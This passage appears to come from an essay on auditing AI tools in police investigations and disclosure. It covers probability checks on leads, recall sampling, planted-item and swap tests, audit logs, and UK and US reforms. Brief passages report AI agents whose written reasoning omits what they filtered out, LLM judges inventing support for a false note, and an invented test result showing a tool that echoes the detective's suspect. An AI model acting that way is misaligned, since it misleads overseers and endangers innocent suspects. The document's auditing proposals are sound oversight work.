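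The software will not yet draft a warrant application, so the detective runs the checks. Venn says she was at work, and her employer's door log shows that her staff card opened the warehouse at 1.55 p.m. The teller had mentioned that the woman signed with her left hand. Venn is right-handed, while Pryce's custody record lists her as left-handed. The fingerprint results from the withdrawal slip have not come back.

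Meanwhile, the blind agent has the footage, the slip, the teller's statement and recent fraud reports, but no suspect's name. It finds that the phone number on the slip also appears in a fraud report from Leicester on 21 April, and asks for footage from the branch there. The defence agent points to the door log and the signature. It also asks for the warehouse's camera footage, because somebody else could have used Venn's card.

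The detective's table looks like this. The last column shows the chance that it was Venn after each row.

| Evidence | If it was Venn | If it was Pryce | If it was someone else | Chance it was Venn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the candidate list | – | – | – | 45% |
| Teller picks Venn from a lineup | 55% | 20% | 20% | 69% |
| Bulletin names Venn | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| Teller remembers a left-handed signature | 5% | 95% | 14% | 40% |
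| Venn's card opens the warehouse door | 3% | 60% | 60% | 3% |

The lineup figures are rounded from the Notre Dame experiment with the largest gallery. The signature figures assume that tellers remember the hand correctly 95% of the time and that one person in ten is left-handed. The bulletin would have named Venn no matter who committed the fraud, so it doesn't change the probability that he did it. If the detective had treated the bulletin as a separate identification with a likelihood ratio of 5, he would have put that probability at 92% after the lineup and might have applied for a warrant that day.

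At the end, Pryce's share has risen to 20%, and 77% belongs to somebody else. Pryce is now the most likely person police can name, which is how a second innocent person could come under suspicion. The same checks apply to her, and the software should show the 77% as prominently as her name.

The list of open contradictions has four entries: the conflict between the door log and the lineup pick, the left-handed signature, the unexplained link to Leicester and the missing fingerprint results. The next steps are to get the two sets of footage and wait for the laboratory results. This is an easy case for the design, since many people have no door log. Without one, Venn would stay at 40%, which is far too low for an arrest.

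### Hard cases

If the software flags 60 oddities in a 900-page file and only four matter, a detective who reads 30 misspelt names and wrong dates will soon stop reading. The software can list first the items that would change the odds of guilt most, along with anything that bears on the four required checks. But small items can add up. If ten independent facts each multiply the odds of guilt by 0.8, together they lower the probability of guilt from 45% to 8%, although none looks important alone. The screen should therefore show the combined effect of the minor items as well as the major ones. Courts weigh undisclosed evidence together for the same reason. Any ranking will also place some important items too low, so somebody has to check a sample of what it leaves out.

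**A fabricated alibi.** Venn might be guilty and have asked a colleague to use her card. The 3% in the table is an estimate of how often a guilty person would manage to fake an alibi like this. If the true figure were 20%, the door log would lower the chance that it was Venn only to 18%. Investigators can test for this by looking for a record that the same helper could not fake, such as the warehouse footage. If the footage shows another woman using the card, the false alibi becomes strong evidence against Venn. Machine records made before the suspect knew about the investigation deserve more weight than statements friends gave afterwards. Guilty people will learn about compulsory checks and prepare for them, but preparing takes effort and often involves another person who may talk.

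A busy officer may type "n/a" in all four boxes. The software should fetch what it lawfully can without him and print his other entries unchanged. A judge who reads "employer not asked" has a reason to send the application back. Because the officer could also avoid the software and type the application himself, the checks will work only if the department or the court refuses applications without them, much as Detroit makes officers attach a report on the face search. An officer determined to ignore the evidence can still do so, but he leaves a record of it.

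Suppose a man has abducted a child and a face search returns Tagg's name. Police should not wait two days for a router log before acting. In both countries they can generally enter a building without a warrant to save a life, and they do not need to be sure Tagg is guilty to go to his door. The software should let a named supervisor override the checks, but it should mark them as outstanding in any draft and keep running them while officers act.

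The checks may be most useful in this kind of case. If the top candidate is right 45% of the time, a team that goes only to his address will be looking for the child at the wrong house in 55 of 100 such cases. With a blind agent and a quick check on the suspect's whereabouts, police could send a second team elsewhere within minutes. The danger is that officers will call ordinary cases urgent, so the software should log every override with its reason, and supervisors should look closely at any unit that uses overrides in cases such as cheque fraud.

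## Testing and auditing what a tool missed

To find out what a tool missed, somebody has to read material that it did not flag. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) by comparing two hypothetical collections with identical flagged items. None of the unflagged items is relevant in the first collection, and all of them are in the second. Someone who reads only the flagged items, however carefully, cannot tell the two collections apart.

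### Recall and elusion

Suppose police collect 500,000 messages from several phones in Owen Tagg's case. A tool flags 20,000, officers read them all, and 40 prove exculpatory. The tool's recall is the share of all the exculpatory messages that it found, or 40 divided by the sum of 40 and the number it missed. To estimate the number missed, an officer reads a random sample of 1,500 of the 480,000 messages the tool set aside and finds no exculpatory ones.

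If an audit finds no exculpatory messages in a random sample of 1,500 from the 480,000 a tool set aside, the elusion rate (the share of set-aside messages that are in fact exculpatory) could still be as high as 0.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a sample of this size would contain no exculpatory messages about 5% of the time. This follows the rule of three: after finding nothing in *n* items, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*. A rate of 0.2% would mean the tool missed 960 exculpatory messages. If it found 40, its recall, the share of all exculpatory messages it found, was 4%.

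A perfect tool would also have produced an empty sample, so all the officer knows is that recall lies somewhere between 4% and 100%.

The range is so wide because exculpatory messages are rare. Suppose only 40 exist, and the tool missed all of them while flagging 20,000 irrelevant messages. Its elusion rate would be about 0.008%, and a sample of 1,500 would contain no exculpatory messages 88% of the time. A vendor could truthfully advertise a near-zero elusion rate even though the tool's recall was zero.

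A larger sample narrows the range, but slowly. The table uses a formula from Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari and assumes that the officer finds nothing exculpatory in the sample.

| To show that recall is at least | The tool can have missed at most | Messages to read |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 960 | 1,500 |
| 20% | 160 | 8,800 |
| 50% | 40 | 33,800 |
| 80% | 10 | 114,400 |
| 90% | 4 | 216,300 |

At ten seconds a message, an officer would need about 318 hours to read the messages in the 80% row. By Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound, supporting the same claim requires reading at least 39,000 messages on average under any audit that is valid wherever the missed messages lie and passes a perfect tool 95% of the time.

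The small sample is still worth reading because it would expose a gross failure. If 1% of the set-aside messages were exculpatory, a random sample of 1,500 would almost certainly include several. Finding even one would be alarming, since it would suggest that the tool had missed about 320 messages and had a recall of about 11%.

To find missed evidence as well as estimate how much there is, an officer should also read the messages likely to contain it. These include messages sent just before and after the flagged ones, messages from the night of the burglary, and messages the tool ranked just below its cut-off. This reading might well turn up the message in which the man selling the laptop complains about his knee. But an officer who finds nothing there has learned little about the rest of the pool, and so needs the random sample too.

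*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) reports an audit of this kind outside policing. Its author used an automated process to select research records, then read a random 200 of the 980,323 that an early stage had discarded. None was eligible, but the author rightly warned that this did not prove omissions were negligible. By the calculation above, the discarded records could still have included about 14,600 eligible ones.

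### Who decides what counts

An audit also depends on the person who reads the sample. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a test of software that searches documents for lawsuits. The law firm Redgrave had taken 45,004 documents from an archive on the opioid industry and had an expert judge a random sample of 1,000. The expert found 73 relevant. A generative AI tool had found 87.7% of them (margin of error 77.9% to 94.2%). An older method, in which software ranked the documents and junior lawyers made the decisions, had found 64.4%.

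Much of that gap came from people disagreeing about relevance. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the junior lawyers had accepted. When Cormack and Grossman let the junior lawyers make the final decision for both methods, the AI tool's recall was 59.5% and the older method's was 64%. They also cite a study in which an archivist judged the same documents twice. The documents marked both times made up only 60% to 81% of those marked at least once.

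Police will face the same problem, and it may be worse. A reader can recognise a message about a bad knee as exculpatory only if they know that a neighbour saw a limping man. An officer who reads 1,500 random messages without having read the neighbour's statement will miss it. If the reader recognises only seven in ten exculpatory messages, finding none in a sample of 1,500 means the tool could have missed up to about 1,370, compared with 960 if the reader recognised every one.

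The Home Office agreed in July 2026 that official guidelines should describe the English disclosure test as objective. Someone still has to apply the test, and a detective who believes Tagg is guilty is a poor choice. A defence lawyer who knows the file could read the same sample separately. The number of items on which the two disagree would itself be a useful result.

### Planted-item tests

Cormack and Grossman could estimate recall from 1,000 documents because about 7% of the documents were relevant. In a typical police file, a random sample that size might contain no exculpatory items. To avoid this problem, testers can run a planted-item test, in which they insert exculpatory items into a copy of a closed case file and count how many the tool brings forward. They should never use a live file, because an invented alibi might reach court.

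If the tool finds 57 of 60 planted items, its measured recall is 95%. Allowing for chance, its recall on items of that kind is roughly 86% to 98%. That range is far more informative than 4% to 100%, but it applies to real items only if the planted ones are as hard to find.

Invented test items may well be easier to find than real evidence. A tester asked to invent an alibi might write "Owen was with me at ten", which contains the suspect's name and the time. Real evidence is often less direct. Suppose the tool finds 95% of direct items and 30% of indirect ones, and half of the real exculpatory items are indirect. Its recall on the real items would be about 63%, although a test that used only direct items would give a figure of 95%.

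Real cases are a better source of test items. Henry Williams's first description of the killer in the Kyles case would make a good one, and so would the blank licence-plate search in Robert Dillon's case. The Home Office has agreed that prosecutors should review each case in which the Court of Appeal quashes a conviction because of a disclosure failure. The reviewers could add the missed item from each case to the test set.

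Testers should change the names and details in well-known cases, because those cases may be in a language model's training data. Cormack and Grossman raise a related worry that results from the opioid documents, which come from a heavily publicised dispute, may not carry over to an obscure one.

The same fact should also appear in several forms, such as slang, a misspelt text, a photograph of a handwritten note or a translated phone call. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe such a stress test, which measures how often a tool misses relevant items or altered versions of them. Testers should report the results separately for each type of evidence, which requires more items than they might expect. If the 60 items are split evenly among five types, finding all 12 alibis shows only that the tool's recall on alibis is at least 78%.

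A tool that flagged the entire file would pass any planted-item test while saving no work, so the report must include how many items the tool flagged. The vendor also has to finalize the tool's design before the test begins. If its engineers use the three missed items to improve the software, they need fresh items to test the new version, because the old ones no longer measure how it performs on evidence it was not adjusted to find.

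### The swap test

A swap test measures whether the tool's findings depend on whom the detective suspects. The tester runs the same file with the detective's theory, without it, and with a different suspect's name in the instruction.

Suppose a tester runs Tagg's file through the tool 60 times. The instruction names Tagg in 20 runs, names another local man, Ryan Moss, in 20, and names nobody in the remaining 20. The results below are invented.

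| Suspect named | Runs that accused Tagg | Runs that accused Moss | Runs that mentioned the limping man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagg | 17 | 1 | 5 |
| Moss | 2 | 16 | 6 |
| Nobody | 3 | 2 | 18 |

The tool accuses whichever suspect the detective names. Once the detective names anyone, it also mostly stops mentioning the limping man, who is evidence in both suspects' favor. With a sound tool, the numbers in each column would be about the same in all three rows.

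Testers have to compare results down the columns, because police may have gathered far more material about Tagg than about Moss. A tool might then reasonably accuse Tagg more often than Moss, but it should not accuse Tagg more often because a detective typed his name. Some differences between runs are appropriate. For example, a question about Moss should bring up Moss's alibi, so testers should leave such items out of the count.

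This test doesn't require knowing who committed the burglary, so a force could run it on a live case before applying for a warrant. It cannot replace the other tests, because a tool that missed the limping man in all 60 runs would pass.

### What an audit log must hold

These tests show how a tool performs in general. To find out what it did in Tagg's case, an auditor needs a log.

| What the log holds | Example | What an auditor could discover |
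|---|---|---|
| Material uploaded, and known material left out | Dale Pinner's phone is in; the constable's notebook is still on paper | The tool never had the neighbour's account |
| Every search, with its exact wording, filters and results | "Tagg" and "laptop", with ten messages returned | Nobody searched for the man with the limp |
| Items set aside, with their rank | The message about the knee came 212th, and the tool passed on the top 20 | The cut-off removed exculpatory evidence |
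| Changes of conclusion | "Unknown man" became "Tagg" one minute after the detective typed the name | The conclusion followed the theory |
| Human overrides | A sergeant waived the alibi check as urgent | Whether the case really was urgent |

The log also needs the software version and the full instructions people gave it. In a recent English case, a police officer used Microsoft Copilot to prepare the victim's statement for the sentencing of Jerome Gibson, who had pleaded guilty to four offences and received 44 months in prison. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) reports that the officer uploaded the victim's interview and told the software that the goal was "to achieve the highest sentence". Checking the statement against the interview might not have revealed the slant, because the statement drew on what the victim had really said, but the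 instruction made it obvious.

The reasoning that AI agents write out as they work is not a full log, because an agent can accurately describe everything it looked at without mentioning what it filtered out. The agent that filtered out the gunman's phone in the Allentown simulation could have carefully explained its choice among the remaining people without mentioning the gunman. The written reasoning can also be wrong, as when some of the judges that Brown and colleagues tested invented support for a false note.

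The software that runs the searches should therefore log every query, whether or not the agent mentions it. The agent's reasoning is still worth keeping because it sometimes reveals the problem, as when one of those judges wrote that it was deferring to an expert.

Logs in approved software do not record what officers do in other tools. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reported in October that the police watchdog was investigating a senior Derbyshire detective for alleged gross misconduct. Handlogten (2026), in *Are your employees using AI tools you haven't approved?*, looked for official US guidance on police use of unapproved AI and found no rule above the agency level. The FBI's security policy for criminal justice data, updated in June 2026, mentions artificial intelligence once, in a passage about detecting malicious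 software.

### Figures a force should publish

Case logs contain personal information about many innocent people, so police cannot simply publish them. They can publish totals. A useful annual report would give, for each tool:

- the number of searches, by type of crime, and how many produced a lead
- the number of leads that proved wrong, and whether police found out before arrest, after arrest or after charge
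- the number of arrests that followed a lead, and how many had independent corroboration beforehand
- the results of elusion samples, including the sample size and the highest number of missed items consistent with the result
- recall on planted items, for each type of evidence, and the share of material the tool flagged
- the results of swap tests
- the number of overrides and the reasons for them
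- the number of cases in which exculpatory evidence surfaced after the tool had searched the file without bringing it forward.

Wrongful arrests should be reported as a share of the arrests that followed a search, rather than of all searches. If a force runs 4,000 face searches and arrests 120 people as a result, nine of them wrongly, the published rate should be 7.5%, not 0.2%.

A police force that records 700 wrong leads and catches nearly all of them before arrest is checking its results, so a high count is not necessarily a bad sign. A count of zero probably means the force is not looking for errors. If newspapers treat wrong leads caught before arrest the same as those that end in arrest, forces will learn to stop recording them.

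The Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, led by Jonathan Fisher KC, said in 2025 that poor data had limited its work and would hinder later evaluation. It asked for figures on staff training, court adjournments, officers' time and the progress of complex cases, none of which measures how much exculpatory evidence the system misses. The Home Office accepted the need for better data.

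### The British reforms

The case for measuring missed evidence grew stronger in July 2026, when the Home Office published the government's response to Fisher's review. The government promised to amend the official Code so that police have no duty to review every item by hand. Officers could use software to identify relevant material and pick out items that might meet the disclosure test, and prosecutors could use it to review large volumes of material. The duty to disclose stays the same, and the response describes technology as "not a substitute for legal duties or professional judgment". But the response sets no minimum recall and does not require anyone to sample what the software set aside.

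A planned cross-agency protocol could fill that gap. It would set principles for using AI in investigations and disclosure, and expectations for testing and record-keeping so that its use can be audited. Police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges would help develop it. The response gives no date for the protocol.

The government also plans a forum on disclosure technology with two groups. One, for police and other operational bodies, would set standards for using the tools and agree how to assess their performance. The other would also include judges and defence lawyers, and would aim for transparency and a shared understanding of how the tools work. The defence would therefore not sit in the group that decides how to assess performance. However, the two groups are meant to agree accuracy metrics between them, so the defence's say in those metrics will depend heavily on the terms of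 reference, which have not yet been written.

Alongside PoliceAI's pilots of summarising tools, the government plans pilots in which software would help write the schedules, the lists of unused material that prosecutors use to decide what to read. A good automatic description would be much more useful than "statement, 2 pages", but a bad one could hide the item just as effectively.

The Code will also allow metadata schedules, which list details such as the sender, recipient and time of each message. Such a schedule would show Tagg's lawyer that an unsaved number messaged Pinner at 10.40 p.m. and again three minutes later. It would not show that the first message offered him something, but she would know enough to ask for both.

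Recommendations 23 and 24 of the Fisher review concern the Disclosure Management Document, in which the prosecution explains how it is handling disclosure. Current guidance already requires one in Crown Court cases brought by the Crown Prosecution Service.

| Fisher's recommendation | What it would require | Government's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Give the defence the document at least seven days before the first main Crown Court hearing, if the defendant is expected to plead not guilty | Too early to commit; it prefers a pilot, which depends on wider court reforms |
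| 24 | Name the technology used and the steps taken to check its quality | Accepted in principle, with the details to be refined |
| 24 | Have an officer certify that the technology was correctly set up and competently used | Declined; any assurance should refer to checks by the whole organisation |

The government worried that a fixed deadline would lead prosecutors to produce poorer documents, and it cited objections to personal certification from police and other operational bodies. Those objections are reasonable, since a detective cannot vouch for a language model that a company built. But an organisation's general approval cannot show that the searches in Tagg's case were any good. An elusion sample from his own file would give some evidence of that, and officers would have to certify only what they had read.

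A separate review of the criminal courts, led by Sir Brian Leveson, proposed letting the defence suggest search terms for unused material and see the results. The government accepted the principle and left the details to the bodies that write court rules. A proposed "intensive disclosure regime" for the most complex cases would require prosecutors to give the court full details of how they had configured their technology, but the government has committed only to exploring a pilot.

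Fisher's Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences rejected the simpler option of letting the defence see everything, concluding that this would require a different philosophy of justice, changes to data protection law and much more public money. The defence therefore cannot draw its own sample from what the software set aside.

These are still mostly promises, and the government that made them has since left office. Meanwhile, *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported in June that forces in England and Wales had paused AI use in court statements because of concerns about accuracy. In October, *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Thorne, 2026) described an instruction to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including preparing court statements.

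### American rules

American rules on telling the defence about AI mostly cover software that writes rather than software that searches. Utah and California require police to disclose when generative AI helped to write a police report, according to The Indiana Lawyer. Campaigners pushed for these laws after criticism of Draft One, a product from the police equipment company Axon that turns body-camera audio into a report. Oklahoma City has a similar policy. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have gone further and banned local police from using AI-written reports.

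Kate Chatfield, who runs the California Public Defenders Association and supported her state's law, said the law may not cover investigative tools such as Longeye because they do not write patrol reports. Lauren Cunningham, the Oklahoma City detective who uses Longeye, said it would be considered "work product", like other tools for organising a case, and that police probably would not have to disclose its use. In American litigation, work product is material that one side prepares for its own use and generally does not have to hand over.

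This view makes some sense, because nobody expects detectives to disclose how they mark up a file. But a search can produce evidence as well as organise it. If software looks for Tagg's phone near the flat and finds nothing, that result helps him. Calling the search log work product could hide the result, even though *Brady* requires prosecutors to disclose favourable material evidence. American courts have not yet settled when prosecutors must disclose that AI helped them obtain evidence or reach a conclusion.

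The Policing Project at New York University's law school has published model language for state and local laws that would cover more. Police would have to keep a public inventory of their AI tools and state in their reports whether and how they used AI. Agencies that failed to do so could face civil lawsuits. Few states have adopted anything like it. Even under these rules, Tagg's lawyer would learn only that police had searched Pinner's phone with AI. She would need the log to learn what they had searched for.

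### Where police, prosecutors and defence lawyers disagree

Police justify using AI by the volume of material they have to review. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an average fraud case now contains more than four million documents, and officers spent about 532,000 hours in 2022/23 on disclosure and case files for cases that prosecutors then dropped. Tim De Meyer, who leads on disclosure for Britain's police chiefs, said that using technology safely and responsibly could make the system more efficient and effective. Officers also miss evidence, so an audit should have them search part of the file without the software and count how many of the same planted items they find.

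Prosecutors are divided. Graham McNulty, director of the Serious Fraud Office, welcomed the British reforms because disclosure has to keep pace with modern volumes of data. Daniel Clark, the chief deputy prosecutor in King County, said that prosecutors are "skeptical by nature" and have to prove their cases beyond a reasonable doubt. Aramis Ayala, a former Florida state's attorney, argued that a detective must be able to testify to what the AI found, because lawyers cannot cross-examine software. That testimony would help with a false lead but not with an omission, since the detective cannot testify about a message that the software did not flag and he did not see.

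Defence lawyers want to know how the tools work and what they left out. In *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm*, Eddison-Cook (2026), a lawyer at the London firm Peters & Peters, welcomed the defence's place in the planned forum but noted that the official press release did not mention it. He asks what a defence team can request, and from whom, if it suspects the prosecution's AI missed something. The government has not answered. Small firms and clients on legal aid may also lack the money and expertise to examine a tool even if they are given the details.

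Eddison-Cook discusses three ways to provide independent scrutiny. A statutory regulator would be independent but slow, and could become a box-ticking exercise. Private companies could move faster, but the best-qualified ones may also sell review software to the police. The third option is for the two sides to share a technical expert, as they often do in civil cases. The expert would explain to the court how the police used the software and whether they did so properly, but would not review the material again. Eddison-Cook doubts that this could cope with the largest cases and worries about its cost.

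Sampling would meet part of that objection, because 1,500 documents take the same time to read whether the file holds 500,000 or four million. At ten seconds each, reading them takes about four hours, though many documents in a fraud case are far longer than a text message. But more exculpatory documents could go undetected in the larger file. If the software set aside nearly all of four million documents and the expert found nothing exculpatory in the sample, as many as 8,000 exculpatory documents could remain unread.
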